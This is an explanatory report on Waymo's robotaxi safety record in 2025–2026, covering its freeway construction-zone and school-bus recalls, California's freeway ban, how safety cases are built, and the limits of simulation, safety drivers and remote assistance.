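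One passenger, Elliot Slade, described a trip of this kind in May to CBS San Francisco. He and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco when their car reached a merge with construction signs and flashing lights. He said the car sped up and police chased it through the construction zone before it left the freeway for a residential area. Waymo gave him three free rides worth up to $40 each, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. This is a single account, but it fits Waymo's description of the defect, that the cars might enter such zones and "drive at speed".

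Waymo's committee met on 19 May, the day after the seven entries, and restricted freeway driving again, pausing it in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The company could do this in a day because it owns every car, controls the routing and could still offer rides on surface streets. A carmaker that had sold the same cars to thousands of private owners would have found this much harder.

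### The fix and the return

Waymo's Safety Board, a more senior group, decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation driving system. These were only the cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver, though some press reports called them the whole fleet.

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow the car if it detected it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures in advance and gave its remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

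The sources differ on when the cars returned to the freeways. In the amended recall filing, Waymo reported that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June. Press accounts put the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a reposted news article, dates the start to 29 July in Phoenix. Both dates could be right, because "operations" can include trips without public passengers. A five-week gap between the first cars and the first customers would match how Waymo opens other services.

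Waymo next reported a closed-lane incident on 1 October, about nine weeks after the July date. Nine weeks without a reported closed-lane incident was weak evidence that the fix worked, because the original service had run for 150 days without any fix before the first incident listed in Waymo's recall.

### October and November 2026

Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes these figures from the documents for the second freeway recall, number 26E086.

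The spring recall listed 13 entries over 38 days, and the autumn recall listed 11 over 40 days. These counts are only a rough measure of how well the fix worked, because the two filings may define an incident differently and Waymo doesn't publish how far its cars drove on freeways in either period. If they drove three times as far in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by about 70 per cent. The 13 spring entries also fell on just three dates, with five cars on one day and seven on another. All the cars run much the same software, so a closure that confuses one may well confuse the next, which makes the 13 entries closer to three independent failures than to 13.

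California's DMV objected to two events in particular. In one, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the other, Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that a crew could clear debris, and a Waymo tried to get past them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and several officers had to block it with their cars.

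The traffic break exposed a gap in the June remedy. Waymo's filing, published by NHTSA, said the company had improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". A traffic break has no cones, signs or workers, only police cars moving across the lanes. Going by that wording, the improvement would not have applied on Interstate 280 even if it worked as Waymo intended.

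Reports differ on when the two events happened. A DMV spokesman put the Burlingame entries on 5 November and the traffic break on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. If he was right, the three Burlingame cars belong to Waymo's first eight incidents, and another three cars made a similar mistake on 9 November. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) placed Burlingame in the week that began on 9 November, which would make the two groups of three the same cars. KQED also put the traffic break in that week, so it may have been imprecise, and the spokesman's exact dates are better evidence. Waymo's total is 11 with either set of dates.

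On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in California, under new rules that let it restrict part of a service without suspending the whole permit. The order became public only on 17 November, so some reports seem to date it a week later. The DMV acted mainly because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", even after the company's earlier restrictions and corrective work. The cars had not hit or injured anyone so far, but that was not much of a defence, because road crews rely on traffic staying out of the closed lane altogether.

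Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other markets, which the order did not require. It continued to operate on surface streets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* noted that losing freeways could change the length and cost of trips and make Waymo less attractive than Uber or Lyft.

### A recall without a final remedy

Waymo filed the second freeway recall on 19 November. It covered 4,488 vehicles, 617 more than in June. According to The Straits Times, Waymo said the defect may cause a car, in unusual circumstances, to enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo had no final remedy when Rivers wrote about the recall on 30 November. Its interim remedy was to stop using freeways.

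That remedy is crude but more dependable than the software fix in June. The routing software has the freeways on its map, so it can keep every car off them whatever the car detects. The June fix relied on the car to assess its situation correctly at each stage. A car that fails to detect that it has entered a closed lane won't slow down, ask remote staff for help or look for a safe place to stop. Waymo never wanted its cars to drive in closed lanes, but that limit could work only if the cars detected when they had crossed it.

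The DMV's order has no end date. CBS News reported that Waymo must first provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and that the DMV will then review that evidence. The DMV's public statements don't require a specific number of miles or months without an incident. Meanwhile, Waymo plans to continue testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, a step its cars in Phoenix moved beyond in 2024.

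## How do operators decide that a car may drive without a human?

In the United States, the company that runs the cars largely decides for itself when they may drive without a human. Some states, including California, require a permit, but in October 2023 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, had no safety test for automated driving. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told San Francisco officials that month that federal recalls came only after problems had appeared on the road (Koopman, 2023).

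A company can't rely on its driverless record at first, because its cars have driven so few miles without a human. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith et al., 2020) reports that by September its cars had driven themselves for over 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of those were driverless. At the Phoenix benchmark Waymo uses now, human drivers would average about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no injury crashes would have been very weak evidence of safety. Waymo had to use simulation, track tests and supervised driving to predict how the cars would perform.

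### Claim, argument and evidence

Companies set out such a prediction in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The evidence might be test results, crash data or inspection records. The argument explains why the evidence supports this safety claim, and a gap in the argument can make good evidence useless.

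Koopman gave an example at a webinar described in ULSE's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). A case that a car will avoid pedestrians might rest on the car steering around pedestrians it has detected and stopping if it can't. A company could support both with hundreds of successful tests, but the car might still hit someone in dark clothing, because both actions depend on detecting the person first. The case also needs a claim that the car can detect pedestrians, with its own evidence.

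In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) analyze the risks of a car that parks itself. They trace a collision with a hidden pedestrian to failures of detection and braking, and trace those failures to fog, poor light, wet surfaces and speed. They then set a measurable limit for each condition in the car's operational design domain.

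UL 4600, an American standard first published in April 2020, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must cover, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the product's life cycle. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Koopman, who helped develop UL 4600, as saying "We're not standardizing the product". Two companies could therefore both comply with the standard and have very different crash rates.

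A safety case also differs from a report of good results because it predicts how safe a particular version will be in particular conditions, before the company releases it there. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes describes what its cars have already done on surface streets, mostly with older software. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes how such results can later confirm or contradict the prediction. Results can also mislead when a car has been lucky. In a talk, Koopman (2024) showed an incident from August 2023 in which nobody was hurt and asked whether that made it safe.

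### How Waymo predicts driverless performance

Webb and colleagues divided the problem into three layers: the hardware, the driving behaviour and the operation of the fleet. To assess driving behaviour, Waymo asks how a version of its software would have performed if it had already been driverless. Engineers can run the new software against recordings of old trips, which lets them cover millions of miles a day, or they can test it on public roads with a specialist aboard and simulate only the moments after the specialist takes over.

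Suppose a specialist brakes because a cyclist has pulled out. The simulation continues the trip as if the specialist had not braked, and estimates whether the car would have hit the cyclist and how badly. The road data are real up to the moment of braking, but the outcome depends on a model of how the cyclist would have reacted, and Webb and colleagues acknowledged that predicting such reactions adds uncertainty.

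They also rejected two easy tests of readiness. Passing an ordinary driving test isn't enough, because examiners rarely see a candidate avoid a crash. It also isn't enough that software doesn't drink or text, because it may make mistakes that sober people don't.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo turns such tests into a safety case. For each test method, Waymo's staff must defend the claims that the pass criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the cars meet it. They record their arguments in a table with columns for evidence, limitations, and alternatives they considered and rejected. The paper describes the method but doesn't include the completed case, and it sensibly warns that a well-made argument doesn't imply a good driving system.

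### The twelve criteria

The top-level claim in Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk". International standards define unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context under society's moral concepts, but this definition does not specify how much risk is too much. European and UN rules use the same idea, with human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025).

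*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the claim that a system poses no unreasonable risk into the twelve criteria Waymo uses to review a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what harm could follow |
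| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in tests and on the road |
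| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Gaps that remain, and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Problems that appear after release, including whether to suspend service |

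Collision avoidance testing and predicted collision risk both use a human benchmark, but for different purposes. In the collision avoidance tests, Waymo puts its software into simulated emergencies, such as a car cutting across its path, and compares it with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. This model driver sets a harder standard than the average driver in Waymo's published crash statistics. The tests leave out emergencies that the Waymo car causes. Predicted collision risk includes them because it estimates crashes per million miles from real and simulated crashes in all kinds of driving.

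The high-severity criterion covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet. If engineers keep finding new kinds of dangerous scenario at a steady rate, many probably remain. A falling rate is reassuring, but it could also mean that the engineers keep searching in the same places.

Waymo publishes no numerical targets for the twelve criteria, so outsiders can see which subjects it examines but not how well a car has to perform. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure.

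### Who makes the decision

At Waymo, each test method has an owner, a technical specialist who reports on the release and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior technical and business managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, a group of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, then approves or rejects the release. The board also made the decision to recall the freeway cars in June 2026.

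The board approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing test. But the executives who set the targets also judge the results. Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve criteria, and no criterion automatically outranks the others, so the executives have to weigh all twelve together. A single event can still block a release, and Favarò and colleagues report that this has happened.

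Approval comes with conditions. The board can exclude dense fog, release the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage or allow more miles in one city than another. A mileage cap limits the expected number of crashes but doesn't reduce the risk per mile, so a cyclist next to one of the cars is no safer.

### A small safety case for closed freeway lanes

Suppose an operator wants to claim that its car does not enter closed freeway lanes. It would first state the context, for example one version of the software on Phoenix freeways, at up to 65 mph, with nobody at the wheel. It would then divide the claim into parts it can test, of which this example has four.

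| Supporting claim | Evidence | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car receives planned closures in time | Road agencies' notices, matched with the time each reached the cars | A car plans a route up a ramp after the agency has announced its closure |
| The car recognises closures nobody announced | Track and simulator tests with cones, signs and police cars; supervised drives past real roadworks | A car passes a row of cones without registering a closure |
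| The car stays out even when another hazard is close | Simulations that combine cones with merging traffic | A car detects the cones but swerves between them to avoid a lorry |
| The operator learns of every entry | Car logs, checked against police and road-crew reports | Police report an entry that the logs don't show |

A single entry into a closure disproves the main claim as worded, whatever the test results were. An operator might prefer to claim a rate, such as fewer than one entry per 1,000 closures encountered. Its cars would have to meet about 3,000 closures without entering one to support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, by the calculation RAND used for deaths. The closures would also need to differ, rather than being the same ramp many times over.

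The operator could also pass every test and still have a bad safety case. If its tests included only closures marked with cones, a perfect score would not show how the car handles a police traffic break like the one on Interstate 280. A reviewer could find that gap before release by asking which kinds of closure the tests left out. Staff could record the answer in the limitations column of Waymo's table, but only if someone thought of police traffic breaks.

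### What other companies have published

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published an outline of its safety case online. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. To support this, Aurora argues that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The outline shows how Aurora breaks down each of these claims, but not the test results behind them. Gatik, another driverless-truck company, has published a framework for assessing its safety case.

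The robotaxi companies' best-known publications are less like safety cases. Zoox's safety reports focus on its vehicle's design, including backup systems and crash protection. Tesla's October 2026 report gives results, in miles and crashes. Cruise published a general safety report in November 2022, and in April 2023 it reported 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. A collision rate couldn't show what a Cruise car would do after hitting someone, which became the central question in October 2023.

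### Can a company judge its own case?

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to deploy the car, so they may look harder for evidence that the car is safe than for evidence that it isn't. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has pointed out this weakness in safety cases generally. Waymo responds that it assigns the writing to certified safety experts who didn't develop or run the test methods. The owners of those methods check the case for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. The writers therefore don't assess their own engineering work, but they and the reviewers all work for Waymo.

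Secrecy makes the problem worse. In 2023, Waymo spokesperson Julia Ilina said that companies typically share full cases with regulators because the cases often contain sensitive business information, according to a copy of a Verge article on The Verge Today. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of security weaknesses would help attackers, but it is harder to see why a company would need to hide the maximum rate at which its cars may enter closed lanes.

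Waymo (2025) announced in November 2025 that outside auditors from TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had examined how it creates claims, gathers evidence and manages its safety case. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff to check whether Waymo followed its own procedures. They found that the safety case programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such cases, and a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. They also spent several days observing Waymo's remote assistance operation and compared its training and procedures with another of the consortium's best practices.

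These audits partly address Koopman's 2023 complaint that companies didn't conform to their industry's own standards. However, Waymo's announcement doesn't mention UL 4600, and it describes an audit of procedures, not of whether a particular release was safe enough. A company can follow a sound procedure and still leave a dangerous situation out of its tests. Five months after the announcement, Waymo's cars began to enter closed freeway lanes.

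An earlier TÜV SÜD review of Waymo's work with emergency services did include driving. The auditors took part in closed-course tests of whether the car recognised officers' instructions and handled accident scenes, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). These tests give more direct evidence about the cars, but only for the software and situations tested. They can't establish how a later version would respond to a police traffic break on a freeway.

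### Does a better average excuse a known defect?

Koopman mainly objects to the idea that a car is safe enough once it crashes less often than people do. A fleet could prevent 100 injuries to car occupants but cause ten extra injuries to children on foot. It would reduce total injuries while shifting risk onto people who never chose to ride in it. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) also object that current definitions of safety concentrate on hazards engineers have already identified and assume human supervision. Elsewhere, they propose requiring a fleet to be safer than human drivers overall, avoid negligent driving, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and follow industry standards.

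Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus with flashing lights and then set off again too soon. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, that all the affected cars had received new software. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus while students were boarding, according to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo's safety case covers the whole service, including remote staff, so the incident is evidence against a claim that the service stops properly for school buses, whichever part of the service failed.

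Waymo agrees that averages aren't enough. Favarò and colleagues see no need to choose between overall crash rates and behaviour in single events, and their criteria include both. Under the risk-management criterion, staff must escalate any risk that stays above "very low" after they try to reduce it, and must resolve it by a deadline. But that wording appears to allow a release with known problems still open, as long as managers have approved each one and the work to resolve it is on schedule.

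There is also a serious argument for tolerating some defects. If a fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers do, suspending the whole fleet over one fault could send its passengers back to more dangerous cars. Koopman concedes that judging robotaxis incident by incident may not be best "on a purely utilitarian basis", but he expects the public to insist on it. His prediction about public opinion doesn't show how many injuries a suspension would prevent or cause.

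An operator can usually address a fault without suspending the whole fleet, though. It can restrict only the part of the service where the fault occurs, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways and kept them on city streets. For the school bus fault, an operator could route cars away from bus stops before and after school until it had evidence that the fix worked. The fleet's low average crash rate is a good reason to keep the rest of the service running, but it doesn't justify driving on those streets in the meantime.

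## Why do rare situations still cause failures after hundreds of millions of miles?

Driving includes a huge number of situations that are each rare but together common, which engineers call the long tail. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a driver, enough to have met almost any situation that arises once in 10 million miles. That is far too few miles to have met most situations that arise once in a billion miles, and there may be thousands of those. Experience also doesn't protect a fleet from new faults, because a software update can make every car fail in a situation it used to handle.

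### The arithmetic of the long tail

The table compares a person who drives 12,000 miles a year with a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace.

| The situation arises once in | One driver meets it every | The fleet meets it every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 83 years | 42 hours |
| 10 million miles | 830 years | Two and a half weeks |
| 1 billion miles | 83,000 years | Five years |

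Most people will never see a once-in-10-million-mile situation, but the fleet has to deal with about 20 a year.

Suppose a thousand different hazards each arise once in a billion miles. Together they arise once in a million miles, so the fleet meets one about four times a week, nearly always a different one. Fixing one hazard prevents only a thousandth of these encounters.

The chance that a fleet has not yet met a particular hazard is e^(−rm), where *r* is how often the hazard arises per mile and *m* is the number of miles driven. For a hazard that arises once in a billion miles on average, that chance is 76 per cent after 271 million miles. Waymo's fleet would therefore have met about 240 of a thousand such hazards. Even if engineers had fixed each of those perfectly the first time it appeared, one of the remaining 760 would still arise about every 1.3 million miles.

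Real hazards aren't all equally rare, so early progress can be misleading. If half the fleet's failures came from ten hazards that each arise once in 10 million miles, the fleet would meet all ten within about seven weeks on average, and fixing them would halve the failure rate. Finding and fixing the rarer hazards behind the remaining failures would take years.

These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows how many hazards there are. But Waymo's record limits how harmful we can assume they are. If each of the thousand hazards injured someone every time it arose, together they would cause one injury crash per million miles. Waymo's total from all causes is about 0.67 per million miles, so most rare situations must end without an injury.

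A new situation causes a failure only if the driver can't work out what to do. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls that his first police traffic break in California confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police cars. When a Waymo encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280, it tried to get past.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. This situation is common for Waymo, which said in January 2026 that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The cars rarely failed to stop, but an update had made that failure possible.

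Waymo's cars have a feature that makes them drive on if the software determines that they are blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software could classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking it, and the car could drive on while children were still getting on or off. The feature had existed for some time without causing this fault. NHTSA published this explanation in Waymo's recall report.

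Waymo had installed the release widely by mid-September. On 22 September, its monitoring flagged a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. After seeing press reports, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, as its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records. Waymo decided on an urgent fix on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer let a car move to clear the way when it should stay stopped for a school bus.

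The recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Austin's school district disagreed, reporting five incidents in November that it said came after Waymo's updates, although some of the cars involved may not have been updated yet. The district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the counts had risen to 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026. Atlanta's count starts in May 2025, so if a Waymo did pass a bus there that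 spring, the August software can't have been the cause.

At least one later failure, in Austin on 12 January, had a different cause. According to the NTSB, the car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote employee wrongly told it that the bus's signals weren't active. The November fix could not have prevented that. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which somewhat supports Waymo's view that human drivers also do badly in this situation.

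On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. NHTSA found that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix, but it has not concluded that the fix failed.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it.

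The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, whereas NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. The fleet also grew. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that it was driving about 2 million miles a week when NHTSA began investigating, which is half its present pace, so incidents per mile may have fallen considerably. But if Waymo's citations are representative, most of the later incidents came in the first four months after the fix, which would suggest that the original fix was weak and that later changes helped more. Outsiders can't settle this because NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*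 (2026), a post on an anonymous news site.

### Police hand signals

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo reached an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. It stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a reposted article, describes this sequence based on Waymo's filing, and it is consistent with the shorter account Waymo gave The Straits Times.

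The car interpreted the officer's signal correctly but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there behind the traffic and that the instruction still applied. A driving system that recalculates its plan many times a second must store the instruction to keep following it.

The car also needs a rule for when the instruction ends. If it discards the instruction too soon, it drives into crossing traffic, but if it waits for a signal from an officer who has left, it blocks the intersection. Hogan adds that the person waving might not be a police officer, or might direct the car onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. Engineers would have to decide what the car should do in each case, and a fix for a hidden officer might not help with any of them.

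Waymo began installing its update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, then filed the recall on 19 November. The fleet drove more than 70 million miles between the crash and the first installations. The school-bus fix had reached every car within eight weeks of the first known event.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, a flood in San Antonio swept away a Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software had detected the water and slowed the car but didn't stop it, and NHTSA's recall report doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a car that stops for every large puddle in fast traffic is likely to be hit from behind.

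The recall covered software going back to 17 March 2022, so the fault may have been in the cars for four years. Waymo's cars had driven over 170 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. But dry miles in Phoenix don't test how a car responds to deep water, and Waymo didn't open its service to public riders in Dallas and Houston until February 2026.

The floods and the school buses therefore show two ways an experienced fleet can fail. The flood fault had probably existed for a long time before the right conditions exposed it. The school-bus fault was new and appeared within days of the software's wide release.

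In all three cases, the car had detected the danger or received the correct instruction. It detected the school bus, the officer and the water, but then made a bad decision. The same was true of some cars that entered closed freeway lanes, where the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Better cameras or lidar alone would not have prevented these failures.

### One fault in every car

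Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, so if one misreads an officer's signal, the driver behind may well read it correctly. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a fault in one is usually a fault in all. Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the vehicles in both the school-bus and flood recalls had the defect. When one car fails, thousands of others would probably fail in the same situation, even if none of them has met it yet.

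Shared software also lets Waymo fix a problem across its fleet quickly, whereas human drivers don't learn from a stranger's mistake in another city. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars for the school-bus recall in 12 days and restricted all 3,791 cars on the day of the San Antonio flood.

But an update can spread a new fault just as quickly, as the August 2025 release did. Operators limit this risk by installing new software on a few cars first, although a small trial can miss a rare failure. Waymo received its 12 citations over about seven weeks. If its cars met 2,000 school buses a week, the low end of "thousands", it received about one citation per 1,200 encounters. A four-week trial on 5 per cent of the fleet would include about 400 encounters and have about a 70 per cent chance of producing no citation. Waymo's own monitoring should catch more failures than the police do, so the trial would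 be more likely to reveal the fault than this figure suggests. Even so, a month without a problem on a small part of the fleet would be weak evidence that the software was safe for the rest.

### How operators search for rare cases

Waiting for every hazard to appear on the road would take decades, so operators try to find them earlier. Waymo described its methods for doing this in an August 2026 company blog post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The post doesn't give separate results for each method, but the recalls provide a rough test of them.

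Closed-loop simulation lets engineers see how a mistake develops, because the other cars react to what the software does. If the simulated Waymo brakes, the car behind it brakes too. In an open-loop simulation, the software drives through a recording, and the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever it does.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a simulator can search for rare events. The simulator adds "adversities" to realistic traffic, each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, when a car comes within 20 metres of another that is moving at least 5 metres per second more slowly, the simulator may make the faster car fail to brake. It raises the probability of dangerous events when they matter most. To recover the real crash rate, engineers have to give these events less weight, so a crash from an event made 1,000 times more common counts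 as a thousandth of a crash. *TeraSim* reports that this makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Simulation works only for the kinds of event that the simulator can produce. Waymo says it has simulated tens of billions of miles, so a once-in-a-billion-mile hazard should have appeared dozens of times. But if the hazard is deep water and the simulator contains none, it will never appear. Sun and colleagues note that most existing traffic simulators cover only short periods, such as eight seconds. Children may take longer than that to board a bus, and an officer may hold traffic for a minute, so a short simulation could end while the car was still correctly stopped, before it made its mistake. Waymo's simulator may not have this limit, but the August 2025 software still passed Waymo's checks.

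Waymo also uses an AI critic, a separate system that reviews driving on the road and in simulation and flags bad behaviour for engineers. The school-bus case gives this approach some support. Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring, without a citation or a complaint, though it doesn't say whether the critic flagged it. The company then took 38 days to decide on a fix and six more to start installing it.

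The third method is an independent validation layer that works while the car is driving. It checks each path that the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a rule or risks a collision. In principle, this should have stopped a car from illegally passing a school bus. Waymo doesn't say when it introduced the layer, so it may not have existed in its present form in 2025. But Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in October and November 2026, after the company had called the layer a "hard backstop". The layer can enforce a rule only if it detects that the rule applies. If it relies on the main software's conclusion that a lane is open or an intersection is clear, it will approve the same mistake.

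Waymo uses vision-language models, which interpret images using knowledge learned from both text and pictures. They are too slow to control the car, so they provide hints to the faster driving software. Waymo's example is an officer using hand signals at the scene of a collision. The company published it three months after the 8 May crash and about a month before the update for that fault. Such a model might well help a car interpret an unfamiliar gesture, but it would not have prevented the May crash unless the car also stored the instruction.

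Waymo's last lesson is that there is no substitute for fully driverless miles, because they reveal situations that simulations and human supervisors can "unconsciously smooth over". The recalls support this, since Waymo traced all three faults to events on public roads after the software had passed its simulations, test drives and reviews.

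## What can safety drivers and remote staff prevent, and where do they fail?

People can usually rescue a driverless car that has recognised a problem and stopped somewhere safe, as long as someone is free to respond and gives the right answer. They help much less when the car doesn't recognise its mistake, when they have only a second or two to act, or when hundreds of cars need help at once.

Besides safety drivers and remote assistants, some operators use teleoperators, who drive a car from a distance using live video.

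| Role | What has to go right | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The person notices the error without a warning, decides to act, and brakes or steers | Often one to three seconds |
| Remote assistant | The car detects its problem and waits safely; someone is free, understands the scene and answers correctly | Seconds, or minutes if the car isn't blocking anyone |
| Teleoperator | The connection holds, the video arrives quickly, and the person judges speed and distance from a screen | Fractions of a second, for as long as the car is moving |

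### Why safety drivers miss errors

A car that hasn't detected a hazard gives no warning of it. At 65 mph, a car heading for a row of cones 90 metres away covers 29 metres a second, so the safety driver has about three seconds to see that it isn't slowing down, decide that it won't, and take over. Waiting to see whether the software will respond uses up part of that time.

Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools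 when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

A company whose software is improving would therefore be wrong to assume that its safety drivers still catch errors as reliably as before. At an average of 25 mph, a driver whose car makes a serious error every 20 miles has to step in about every 48 minutes. If the car improves to one error every 1,000 miles, the driver waits about 40 hours, a full working week, and is more likely to miss the error when it comes. The street is still safer overall. If the luggage figures applied to driving, a 50-fold drop in errors would leave about one-twelfth as many uncaught errors, even with the driver's miss rate rising from 7 to 30 per cent.

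City traffic gives a driver more to look at than a clock face does, so the laboratory percentages are only a guide. But safety drivers can still fail to prevent deaths on the road. Uber's test car had one aboard when it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### Giving advice and driving remotely

A remote assistant doesn't have to watch for errors, which avoids much of the vigilance problem. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff worked. Aurora (2026) replied that its driverless trucks should remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that its agents don't monitor particular cars. Each request goes to an available agent with the right training, who might check whether a car is clean or suggest a path round an obstacle. Waymo says the average wait is "a matter of seconds" and that the car resolves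 the vast majority of requests itself before the answer arrives.

For some requests, however, the car stays where it is until someone replies. A slow or wrong answer matters far more then, and both failures described below involved such requests.

Teleoperation is harder because the remote driver needs a continuous, up-to-date view of the road. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph, and almost nine metres at 65 mph.

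Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort. Its staff can take control at up to 2 mph, or drive at up to 10 mph if the car's own system grants access. Waymo says it doesn't use remote drivers, but it has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. In February 2026 it said it had never used the tool outside training. With these controls, remote staff can move a stranded car out of the way, but they can't prevent a crash at normal driving speed.

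### How much help do the cars need?

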